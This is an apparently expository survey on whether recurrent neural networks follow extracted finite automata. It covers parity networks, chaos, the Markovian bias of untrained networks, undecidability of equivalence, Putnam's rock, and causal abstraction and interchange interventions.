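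The model's other predictions are more informative. No strings merged below a certain length. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights, and found a sharp boundary. On one side, the networks had learned a tree and did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols, while on the other they had a finite number of states and perfect accuracy. All these networks had fitted their training data, so training accuracy could not show which mechanism a network had learned.

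The average distance between hidden vectors never decreased during training, so contraction of the whole hidden space does not explain why the vectors merged.

The simple model does not explain why the tree appears first, because it predicts that vectors with the same future outputs will approach each other from the start. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that these vectors first move apart because they change at different speeds during learning. A string of n symbols passes through the update rule n times, so a change in the weights affects the hidden vectors of longer strings more. A second model that allows for different speeds reproduces the early separation. In the network, this separation was also more common between strings that differed more in length.

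Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh units and with randomly generated automata of up to seven states. Their theory leaves out regularisation, noise and interactions among more than two vectors, so it may not explain everything that happens in larger networks.

### Redundant states and longer strings

The merger condition helps explain why the final parity automaton kept so many redundant states. Hidden vectors for short strings do not meet the condition, and some longer strings with the same parity did not merge, perhaps because their vectors never came close enough. Excluding the empty string, about 1.05 million pairs of training strings have the same parity. If the 103,460 mergers all come from one network, about nine-tenths of these pairs did not merge.

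An automaton with redundant states can still support a claim about strings of any length. Suppose every hidden vector reached after ten symbols is also reached by a shorter string. Reading another symbol then leads to a vector that some training string has reached, with the correct output. The same holds for every later symbol, so the network never leaves the set of hidden vectors that the training strings reach.

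Van Rossem and Saxe state a weaker requirement, that the training strings should have as many symbols as the task's automaton has states. This is not quite enough if the learned automaton has redundant states. Some of these states might be reached only by the longest training strings, and the training data would then not constrain where they lead.

The argument also treats vectors as identical when they are only very close. It therefore holds only if small differences don't grow, which Casey's robustness assumption would ensure if c were larger than the differences. The network's performance on strings of 10,000 symbols suggests that they don't grow, but doesn't prove it.

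### Random switching on a continuous orbit

Parity and the Tomita grammars are deterministic, but a hidden Markov model switches between discrete states at random, and each state emits symbols with its own fixed probabilities. A network could imitate one by having a separate fixed point for each state, with noise occasionally pushing it from one to another. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, found a different mechanism.

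Researchers gave networks of ReLU units random numbers as input and trained them to produce sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. The simplest Markov model had two states and a 5 per cent chance of switching between them at each step. One state nearly always emitted the first of three symbols, and the other the third.

When Torre and colleagues switched off the input, the trained network settled at a single fixed point wherever it started. With random input, its hidden state circled around a closed orbit. It moved slowly through two regions, each with its own dominant output symbol, and quickly between them. The researchers ran the network repeatedly from the same hidden vector with different noise. Runs that started in a slow region spread out, and only some crossed to the other slow region. Runs that started on a crossing followed almost the same path.

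A "kick-zone", where small changes in the input determine whether the network switches, lies between each slow region and the crossing. Two groups of three units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, start the crossings, one group for each direction. They are off in the slow regions, near the ReLU threshold in the kick-zones, and on during the crossings. Two larger populations of units accumulate the noise, and each excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

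Interventions support this account. Silencing the kick neurons or removing the noise that drives them trapped the network in its current slow region. Doubling either one made the network overshoot the opposite region. Changing units outside these populations left the switching intact. Torre and colleagues compare the mechanism to self-induced stochastic resonance, in which a system with slow and fast parts turns noise into fairly regular oscillations.

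Mapping each slow region to one state of the Markov model does not give an exact bridge map. A Markov model is equally likely to leave a state however long it has been there, but the network is much more likely to switch soon if it is already in a kick-zone. A faithful machine would therefore need extra states to record how far the network has moved towards switching. The network did reproduce the model's output statistics, but three of the four measures that Torre and colleagues used involve only single outputs or pairs of successive outputs, and could miss a difference in timing.

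The number of slow regions can also differ from the number of states. Torre and colleagues trained networks on chains of up to five states, whose output probabilities change gradually along the chain. Longer chains did not produce more slow regions. The networks produced the intermediate probabilities by changing the angle between the readout and the plane of the orbit. For models with three fully connected states or four states in a ring, the networks developed several orbits, each joining a pair of slow regions by the same mechanism.

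### Which premises hold, and for which tasks?

Casey's theorem guarantees a bridge map for any finite-state task if the network is robust. To apply the theorem, researchers have to establish robustness for each network. Oliva and Lago-Fernández provide good experimental evidence of robustness for simple regular languages and addition, including from interventions. For parity, van Rossem and Saxe come closest to deriving the network's behaviour on strings of every length, because merging can confine the network to a finite set of hidden states.

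The case for reduction is weaker for the random languages that Michalenko and colleagues studied. There the transition equation holds only approximately and for a coarser automaton, so a derivation would yield only some of what the minimal automaton implies. The case is also weaker for hidden Markov models. Torre and colleagues explain the switching well, but they do so through an orbit and its noise and do not reduce the discrete model state by state.

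If the single feedback unit in the base-4 addition network does store the carry, the bridge law refers to one activation rather than a list of clusters. The weights then explain why nothing else about the earlier digits affects the next step.

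## When does extraction return an automaton that the network does not follow?

Most extraction methods return an automaton for any network. A grid search labels the boxes it visits, k-means produces as many clusters as the user specifies, and L* always has a current hypothesis automaton. A network follows an automaton only if a bridge map satisfies the three equations on the strings in question. An extracted automaton can look convincing even when no such map exists, and it can also be correct for reasons unrelated to training.

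### Nearby hidden states that separate

Kolen gave an early warning in *Fool's Gold* (1994), describing a network with three tanh units and no input. The network outputs A when the first unit's activation is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen placed 1,000 hidden vectors in a ball of radius 0.01 and repeatedly applied the update rule to all of them. By the seventh step, some gave A and others B. By the seventeenth, they were spreading along a sheet, and by the fiftieth they covered the whole attractor, the region where the network's hidden states stay in the long run. The largest distance between any two vectors grew exponentially until it was limited by the size of the attractor. This sensitivity to initial conditions is one of the defining features of chaos.

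Suppose an extraction method puts the whole ball in one part of its partition. If every part had a single output and a single successor, all 1,000 vectors would give the same outputs at every step. Their outputs differ at the seventh step, so the output equation or the transition equation must have failed by then. Smaller parts only delay the failure, because a smaller ball also spreads over the attractor.

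The same paper gives a simpler example, in which the hidden state is one number h between 0 and 1, and the update rule doubles h and drops the whole-number part. If the output is A when h is below 0.5 and B otherwise, the outputs spell out h in binary, with A for 0 and B for 1. Any two different values of h therefore eventually give different outputs, so no two hidden states are equivalent. Cutting the range into equal intervals does not help, whether there are eight or eight thousand, because doubling stretches each interval over two of them.

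An automaton may still describe the system from a single starting value. From exactly 1/3, the system alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, and a two-state machine describes its outputs perfectly. If the system starts 0.001 higher, the machine's output is wrong after eight steps. The bridge map is therefore valid only for the orbit that starts at 1/3, and not for nearby ones.

Casey's theorem excludes systems like Kolen's because it assumes that outputs stay correct under noise of some fixed size. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that rounding errors add some noise to any network on a digital computer. Kolen's objection therefore does not count against extraction from robust networks, but anyone relying on extraction still has to show that a given network is robust. The objection also leaves open how often the problem arises in practice. Kolen wrote down the network's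 update rule instead of training the network on a language, whereas when Oliva and Lago-Fernández displaced the hidden states of trained networks, the states returned to the expected clusters.

Some researchers responded by changing the network. In 1993, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced the continuous activations with a step function, which leaves only finitely many hidden states. Kolen replied that the activations then cluster only in the sense that a digital circuit clusters its states, and that efficient algorithms for learning regular languages already existed. He still accepted extraction as an engineering method. The network's dynamics may not matter to someone who wants an automaton and intends to discard the network, but a reduction needs them as its premises.

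### Clusters in untrained networks

*Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, 2004) showed that a recurrent network's hidden states form well-separated clusters before any training, as long as the initial weights are small, which they usually are. Finding such clusters in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that it has learned an automaton.

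With small weights, the update rule for each symbol is a contraction. It multiplies the distance between any two hidden vectors by at most some number C below 1. If two histories end in the same r symbols, their hidden vectors are therefore at most

Cʳ√N

apart, where N is the number of units and each activation lies between 0 and 1. For 16 units and C = 0.6, the limit is about 0.31 after five shared symbols and 0.02 after ten. Histories with the same recent symbols form tight clusters, whatever came earlier.

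These clusters can even have deterministic transitions. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, describe a family of very simple contractions, one of which has a single unit:

hₜ = (hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)/2

If h starts at 0.5 and the inputs are 0 and 1, the first binary digit of h is the latest symbol and the second is the symbol before it. Dividing the range of h into quarters therefore gives one part for each pair of recent symbols. Each part has exactly one successor for each input, so the partition satisfies the transition equation without error, even though the network has not been trained. A learned readout could use these parts to report whether the last two symbols were equal. The network would then follow the extracted automaton, but learning would have contributed only the readout. The parts do not determine parity, since each contains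 histories with an odd number of ones and histories with an even number.

The same limitation applies to contractions in general. A definite memory machine is a finite automaton that uses only a fixed number of recent symbols. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that such a machine can approximate any contractive network as closely as one likes on inputs of any length. These machines cannot compute parity or recognise any of the seven Tomita grammars, because two strings can share any number of final symbols and still need different answers. Correct answers on very long strings are therefore evidence that training has changed the network's dynamics. Correct answers on strings of at most ten symbols are weaker evidence, because a window of ten symbols contains the whole string.

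To measure what training adds, Tiňo and colleagues clustered the hidden states of networks with 16 recurrent units, before and after training, and estimated the probability of each next symbol from the cluster alone. They kept the network's own update rule, so the results concern the clusters, not an extracted transition table. They also fitted variable-length Markov models, which predict the next symbol from the most recent symbols and look further back only where it helps. The scores below are the average surprise per symbol, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is an even guess among four symbols.

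| Data | Markov model | Clusters before training | Clusters after training | Trained network's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of a chaotic laser | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Nested strings such as 1243 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Clusters from untrained networks predicted the laser data better than the Markov model did, and training improved them only slightly. Training made a large difference on the nested strings, where each 3 must match an earlier 1 and each 4 an earlier 2. It closed roughly four-fifths of the gap between the untrained clusters' score and the best possible score of about 0.48.

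The natural control is to repeat the extraction on the same network with its initial weights, and to fit a finite-memory model to the same data. Only an improvement over both is evidence that the network has learned something. Most of the extraction studies described earlier lack this control. However, their tasks are mainly Tomita grammars, which make a finite-memory explanation unlikely for networks that succeed on long strings.

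### Networks with no small automaton

Extraction can also fail because no finite automaton matches the network's behaviour, or none of manageable size does. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with rational weights and unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) explain in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the main idea is to store an entire stack of symbols in a single activation.

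The standard version encodes a stack as a number q, writing each 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is 3/4 + 1/16, or 13/16. To push another 0, the network divides q by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 29/64. To remove it, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1, which restores 13/16. The top symbol is a 1 exactly when q is at least 3/4. Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, and the construction in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) uses three units for each stack: one for its contents, one for its top symbol and one to test whether it is empty.

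Each symbol on the stack takes up two binary digits of q, so a 32-bit activation can hold at most 16 symbols. No real network has the unlimited memory that the theorem requires, and the theorem gives no reason to think that training finds such a construction.

Counting is much more realistic. An LSTM can add to the old value of a memory cell at each step, and a count stored this way needs only a few more bits as it grows. A GRU averages its old and new values, which keeps them within a fixed range. According to Marzouk and de la Higuera, other researchers have shown that LSTMs can simulate counter machines even with limited precision, while GRUs cannot. As with the ReLU network that compares ones and zeros, the size of an automaton extracted from a counting LSTM depends on the length of the test strings.

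There may be no small automaton that matches a network, even when a small automaton can do the network's task. Weiss and colleagues suspected this of their email network because even the 134-state automaton agreed with it barely more often than chance. But L* had run out of time, so a better automaton may still exist.

Partly trained networks may be in a similar position. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) compared extraction methods on such networks using ten random seeds. L* failed to produce a valid automaton from LSTMs and GRUs for grammars 3 and 7, and its results for grammars 5 and 6 varied widely. Clustering methods, including k-means, were more stable. That stability is useful to someone who wants an automaton for the task, but it could mislead someone attempting a reduction, because a majority vote can produce a tidy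 automaton from a network that does not follow one. L*'s failure might then be the more accurate result.

### The automaton that every digital network has

An easy reply to all these examples is that a network on a real computer stores its activations with a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many hidden states and must be a finite automaton. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states that a recurrent network with D units at k bits each is an automaton with at most 2^(kD) states.

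| Network | Units | Bits per unit | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built parity network | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A slightly more precise network | 2 | 8 | 65,536 |
| Kolen's network | 3 | 32 | about 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network | 100 | 32 | about 10⁹⁶³ |

The reply is correct, but it does not support a reduction. Each state of this automaton is a hidden vector, its transition table is the update rule written out case by case, and the bridge map sends every vector to itself. Such an automaton exists for any weights, including random ones, so we cannot use its existence to tell whether a network has learned parity or nothing.

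The automaton may also describe the rounding more than the update rule. If the doubling system starts at 1/3 and keeps only eight binary digits, each doubling shifts one digit out, so after eight steps h is 0 and the output is A from then on. With sixteen digits, the alternation lasts for sixteen steps. Both versions are finite automata, but neither matches the two-state machine that describes the exact system. An automaton that explains a network should have far fewer states than the bound, and it should not change when the activations are stored with more bits.

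### A correct automaton from a drifting network

Extraction can return exactly the right automaton from a network that stops following it on longer strings. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues worked out how this happened in a network with two recurrent units. They trained it on a machine with four states, numbered here from 1 to 4. The symbol b moves the machine to the next state until it reaches state 4, where it stays. The symbol a leaves the state unchanged and outputs its number.

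The trained network reproduced all its training strings, including runs of five a's. To follow the machine indefinitely, it would need four separate places where its hidden state could stay while the network read a's. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues found only two attracting fixed points, one for state 1 and one for state 4. A third had existed for part of the training and then disappeared.

The network's hidden states for states 2 and 3 lay close to a saddle point, on either side of the boundary between the two attracting fixed points. Hidden states near a saddle move slowly, approaching it from some directions and leaving it along others. The network therefore seemed to stay in state 2 or state 3 for the first few a's. As more a's arrived, the hidden state for 2 drifted to the fixed point for 4, and the hidden state for 3 to the fixed point for 1.

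The delay depends on how close to the boundary the hidden state starts. If each input a multiplies its distance from the boundary by 1.5, a hidden state that starts 0.01 away needs eight steps to get 0.2 away, and one that starts 0.0001 away needs nineteen. A network that places its states slightly better can therefore pass any test with short strings and still have the problem. If the partition separates the four regions and the recorded strings are short, extraction returns the correct four-state machine. The network for grammar 4 that was perfect on short strings and almost always wrong at 200 symbols may have drifted in the same way, though Wang and colleagues did not examine its fixed points.

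Tiňo, Horne and colleagues draw a state degradation diagram to find such failures. For each state that a symbol should leave unchanged, they take the shortest string that leads to it, append more and more copies of the symbol, and test the network with short suffixes that distinguish the machine's states. If the network responds as the machine would from a different state, they draw an arrow to that state. The diagram has no arrows if the network mimics the machine exactly. In a larger network, trained on a machine from a database of circuits, two states drifted to a fixed point that matched no state of the machine. A network with three recurrent units, given the four-state task, developed all four attracting points and generalised correctly.

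### Can one prove that a network and an automaton agree?

A general test for equivalence would detect all of these failures, but no such test exists for networks with unlimited precision. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks assign the same weight to every string. An algorithm can decide this for two deterministic weighted automata, though, in time that grows with the cube of their total number of states.

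Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the problem remains undecidable when one of the two is an automaton with a single state. The alphabet has one symbol, a, and the automaton gives a string of n a's the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any Turing machine and build a ReLU network that simulates one step of it for each a. One unit stays at 0 until the machine halts, and then becomes 1.
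2. Let the output depend only on that unit. As long as it is 0, the network gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the string, exactly as the automaton does.
3. If the machine ever halts, the network's probabilities change. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent only if the machine never halts.
4. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so none can decide whether the two are equivalent.

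No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, since the distance would be zero exactly when they are equivalent. Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable but still extremely hard in the worst case. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether the result extends to activation functions such as tanh, and whether an algorithm can decide equivalence between an ordinary deterministic automaton and a network that accepts the strings whose probability exceeds some cut-off.

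If a network and an automaton each assign probabilities that add up to 1 over all strings, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs between them by more than a given amount c. It checks strings until the remaining ones have a total probability below c in both models, so none of them can differ by more than c. Deciding this for strings up to a given length is NP-hard, even for networks that store each activation and weight in two bits.

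However, drift barely affects this measure. Under the one-state automaton, strings with ten or more a's have a total probability of about 0.001. A network could match the automaton on shorter strings and behave completely differently on longer ones without any string's probability differing by more than 0.001.

These worst-case results do not rule out verifying a particular network. Checking six transitions was enough to verify the hand-built parity network. For a network with two eight-bit units and two input symbols, a computer could check all 131,072 possible transitions. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that checking the equivalence of deterministic automata takes only polynomial time, but that time is polynomial in the number of states, so the check is infeasible for 10⁹⁶³ states. For larger networks, a proof has to use the structure of the update rule, for example by showing that it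 maps each region of hidden states into the correct next region.

### Checks on an extracted automaton

No single test rules out all these failures, but each suggests a check that researchers can carry out on a trained network:

1. Displace the hidden state slightly within each part of the partition, and run the original and the displaced state on the same continuations. If their outputs soon differ, the part does not behave as one state, as in Kolen's network.
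2. Repeat the whole extraction on the network's initial weights, and fit a finite-memory model to the same data. If either does nearly as well, the clusters are not evidence of a learned automaton.
3. Refine the partition, or give L* more time and longer strings, and see whether the number of states after minimisation levels off. Continued growth suggests a counter, or a network with no small automaton.
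4. Store the activations at a different precision and extract again. If the automaton changes, it may describe rounding errors.
5. For each symbol that should leave a state unchanged, run the network on a long series of that symbol and look for an attracting fixed point in the correct region. For symbols that should move the machine round a cycle, look for an attracting cycle. This detects the slow drift that short strings miss.
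6. Measure fidelity to the network, not accuracy on the task, and report it separately for each string length. An average dominated by short strings can hide a complete failure on long ones. Any claim about longer strings than those tested needs an argument from the update rule, because no general equivalence test can supply it.
7. Repeat the extraction with other random seeds and numbers of clusters. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) reports the same uneven success rates as Wang and colleagues, so one successful run is weak evidence. Agreement between runs is also insufficient without the other checks, since a majority vote can produce the same wrong automaton every time.

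## Can one network realise several different automata at once?

The hand-built parity network realises both a two-state and a three-state machine, but these differ only by a pair of equivalent states. A network that realised automata with quite different internal structure would be a more serious problem, because an extracted automaton might then reflect the researcher's choices more than the network. In the 1980s, philosophers made a similar objection to automata as theories of the mind, and recent experiments on neural networks have revived it.

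### A rotating point

Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at the wheel at regular intervals and writes *l* if the dot is in the left half and *r* if it is in the right half. A run of *r*'s followed by a run of *l*'s counts as one sentence. The dot spends equal time in each half, so the two runs differ in length by at most one.

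At a fixed speed, the wheel produces at most three different sentences, which a finite automaton can recognise. Kolen and Pollack therefore collect sentences from many wheels turning at different speeds, or from one wheel whose speed drifts. The resulting language is not regular, because a machine that recognises it must compare runs of any length. It is context-free, so a machine with a stack can recognise it, for example by adding a token for each r and removing one for each l.

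Suppose the observer now divides the circle into three regions and writes r, c or l. Each sentence then has three runs of nearly equal length. A stack can compare the second run with the first, but this uses up the tokens it would need for the third. The language therefore belongs to the larger class of context-sensitive languages and is no longer context-free, although the wheels are the same. An observer who keeps the original two regions but ends each sentence after the next run of r's also gets a context-sensitive language.

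Kolen and Pollack conclude that a physical system has no complexity class of its own, because the class depends on how it is observed. Kolen later applied this to extracting automata from networks, writing that "the researcher's bias" determines that a dynamical system is equivalent to a finite automaton.

The wheel supports the general conclusion better than the conclusion about extraction. It has no outputs until an observer chooses the regions, whereas a trained network has a readout. The bridge-map equations require every part of a partition to have a single output. Of the five ways to group the parity network's three hidden vectors, three put (1, 0) together with a vector that has a different output, which leaves only the two machines already described. Researchers still have some freedom in interpreting the readout, as when Jacobsson, Frank and Federici sorted a network's next-word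 predictions into five classes, but most partitions are wrong once the outputs are fixed.

### Putnam's rock

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. If so, a rock realises whatever automaton a mind realises, and having a mind cannot be a matter of realising the right automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument for an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B:

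1. Observe a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and divide the period into seven intervals of one minute.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps changing it. Its states in the seven intervals therefore form seven sets that don't overlap, s₁ to s₇.
3. Define A as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

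The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched only a trace, the sequence of states on one run, whereas realisation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. The rock would have to go from A to B however it came to be in A, but a slight change in its surroundings could have put it in a different state. Every transition in the automaton's table must also hold, including those that did not occur between 12:00 and 12:07. Chalmers does not object that A and B are unnatural, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

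In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies with the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite period. A trace is not enough for a reduction, because a reduction has to support claims about strings that nobody has run through the network.

We can compute what a network would have done on inputs it was not given. The input 1, 1, 0, 1 takes the parity network through only three of its six transitions. A machine that returns from Odd to Even on a 0 would have the same trace on this input. But the update rule keeps the network at (1, 0) if it receives a 0 there, so it stays in Odd and does not realise that machine.

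Networks without input are closer to Putnam's rock. Chalmers concedes that a system realises every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock and a dial. A clock reliably passes through a fixed sequence of different states, and a dial keeps its initial setting. Kolen's chaotic three-unit network is a good clock if its arithmetic is exact, and its starting vector can serve as the dial. Chalmers's condition therefore lets us label its successive hidden vectors with the states of any automaton that has neither inputs nor outputs. The labels become much harder to defend if they must also match the network's outputs and apply to nearby hidden vectors, as Casey's robustness requires.

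### Networks that keep every input

An automaton with inputs is harder to realise, because each state may have several successors. But Chalmers found that the same problem arises for any system with an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Together with a dial, such a system realises every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. This follows from labelling each memory state with the automaton state that the same inputs lead to. All the automaton's transitions then hold, including those that never occur. In one of Chalmers's examples, a machine that always outputs 0 also realises a machine that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless of the answer.

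A recurrent network can easily be an input memory. For example, the untrained one-unit network that averages its old value with each new symbol is an input memory if its arithmetic is exact. With a readout that gives the parity of the stored symbols, it realises the two-state parity machine. It also realises the four-state machine that counts ones modulo 4, which the hand-built network does not.

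Van Rossem and Saxe's network was similar at its tree stage, before merging began, so on its training strings it realised every automaton that gave the correct parity. Merging ruled out many of these automata, because two strings that share a hidden vector must share an automaton state. The number of automata a network realises therefore depends on how much information it discards about past inputs.

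Chalmers responded to the input-memory problem by replacing finite automata with combinatorial state automata. Their states are vectors, and each component of a vector must correspond to a separate physical part with its own transition rule. One can test whether a part of a network plays its role by changing only that part.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction makes tests of this kind precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. The simplest interventions replace a mechanism with a constant. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if there are two maps, τ for values and ω for interventions,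 such that

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i, where Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must agree with translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. The bridge-map equations require this kind of agreement only for ordinary steps.

These causal models contain no cycles, so a recurrent network has to be unrolled, with a separate set of variables for the hidden state after each symbol.

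An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. For a recurrent network and an automaton, it works as follows:

1. Choose a base string, a source string and a step t.
2. Run both systems on the source string as far as step t. Record the automaton's state and the part of the hidden state that is supposed to correspond to it.
3. Run both systems on the base string as far as step t, then replace their current values with the recorded ones.
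4. Let both read the rest of the base string, and compare their outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of trials in which the outputs agree.

### A swap on the parity network

Let the base string be 1, 1, 0, 1, and let the source string begin with 1, 0. After two symbols, the base string takes the network to (1, 1), which is Even, and the source string takes it to (1, 0), which is Odd. The last two outputs on the base string are normally 0 and 1. Switching the automaton from Even to Odd after the second symbol changes them to 1 and 0, so the swap in the network should do the same.

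Replacing the whole hidden state produces the right outputs, but this adds very little, because the network then behaves as it would on the string 1, 0, 0, 1, and any network that computes parity correctly will pass. Replacing only part of it is more informative. The table shows the results for this base string and for 0, 0, 0, 1, where the outputs should also change from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0.

| Part swapped | Hidden state after swap, base 1, 1, 0, 1 | Last two outputs | Hidden state after swap, base 0, 0, 0, 1 | Last two outputs |
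|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0 |
| o only | (1, 1) | 0, 1 (wrong) | (1, 0) | 1, 0 |
| a only | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 1 (wrong) |
| Difference o − a, keeping the sum o + a | (1.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1, 0 |

The difference between the two units' activations stores the state, though neither unit stores it alone. Swapping this difference produces hidden vectors that the network never reaches on its own, so no input string could have provided this evidence. The swap always works because the update rule and the readout depend only on the difference.

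A perfect interchange score does not show that the network realises an automaton. The modulo-4 machine also scores 100 per cent on this network, because its outputs after a swap depend only on parity, but the network does not realise it because there is no bridge map between them. Causal abstraction also requires the internal states to match, which the score does not measure.

### Counting explanations of small networks

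Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained feedforward networks, which pass an input through a series of layers and carry nothing over to the next input. The networks computed simple logical functions and were small enough to allow nearly exhaustive searches. The main example computed the XOR of two inputs using two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways:

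- They looked for circuits, subsets of the units and connections that computed XOR on their own, and then for ways to interpret the units as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.
- They took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of units that could represent those gates with perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

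Many of these explanations are less opposed than one might infer from the totals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they merely locate the same algorithm in different units, so redundant units can raise the count greatly. The more striking result is that both algorithms fitted, because their intermediate steps differ. One can compute XOR, for example, as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

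Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, though the effect levelled off after about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

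These results apply only indirectly to recurrent networks. A small XOR network could serve as the update rule for streaming parity. Its interpretations would then differ on how the network computes each transition, but they could all have the same two states, Even and Odd, with a 1 switching between them. The automaton may therefore be unique even if the circuit that computes its transitions is not. Feedback might also rule out some interpretations, since each step's output has to work as an input to the next, but Méloux and colleagues did not test this.

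### Maps that align almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, present a more general challenge. Their alignment maps are invertible functions that describe a layer's activations in new coordinates. One swaps some of the new coordinates and converts the result back into activations. The map from o and a to their difference and sum is a linear example. Sutter and colleagues prove that if nonlinear maps are allowed too, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

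1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings can.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. For every layer and every output, some activations in that layer produce that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition makes every layer an input memory in Chalmers's sense. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed. The third condition ensures that some activations produce the output the algorithm requires after a swap. The theorem covers only swaps whose values come from actual inputs. The fifth condition restricts the theorem to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, just as Chalmers's argument applies only to automata with the right outputs.

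In experiments, Sutter and colleagues also aligned algorithms with networks that could not do the task. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives or says something to the other, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size. On the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

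Untrained networks can have both clusters of hidden states and a perfect alignment found with a nonlinear map, so such an alignment is no better evidence of a learned algorithm than the clusters are. But a map may exist and still be hard to find. In a smaller network, one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every type of map, and further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was not powerful enough.

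Sutter and colleagues restrict their work to models without cycles. An unrolled recurrent network has no cycles, so a similar argument could apply to it if every input string leads to a different hidden state. The hand-built parity network doesn't meet this condition, because it has only three hidden vectors for all strings. Van Rossem and Saxe's trained network comes closer, since most pairs of training strings with the same parity kept separate hidden vectors. No network with finite precision can meet the condition on strings of unlimited length.

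A finite automaton also needs the same bridge map at every step, whereas an unrolled network could have a different map for each. This requirement excludes some contrived alignments, but not those of the one-unit input memory, where a single map works at every step if the arithmetic is exact.

### Should the maps be restricted?

Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of some invertible redescription of the system, a principle they call "no computation without abstraction". They give an example to show how permissive this is. The task is to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or both are mismatched. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Another circuit checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second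 pair separately. The second pair's result can still be recovered by comparing the first pair's result with the final answer, so under a suitable redescription the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm.

Allowing only linear maps would exclude this case, because checking whether two values are equal is not linear. Forbidding all redescription would be too strict. In an earlier study of a network trained on the same task, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of units, but succeeded after rotating the activations. Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own physical part would have ruled out their result.

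A linear restriction could also exclude states that recurrent networks really use. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and others, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction in hidden space and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude, an arrangement that a search limited to linear maps would miss.

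Restricting the maps does not restore uniqueness either. Méloux and colleagues worked with the original units, without rotating the activations, and still found 159 mappings. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may add something the network has not learned.

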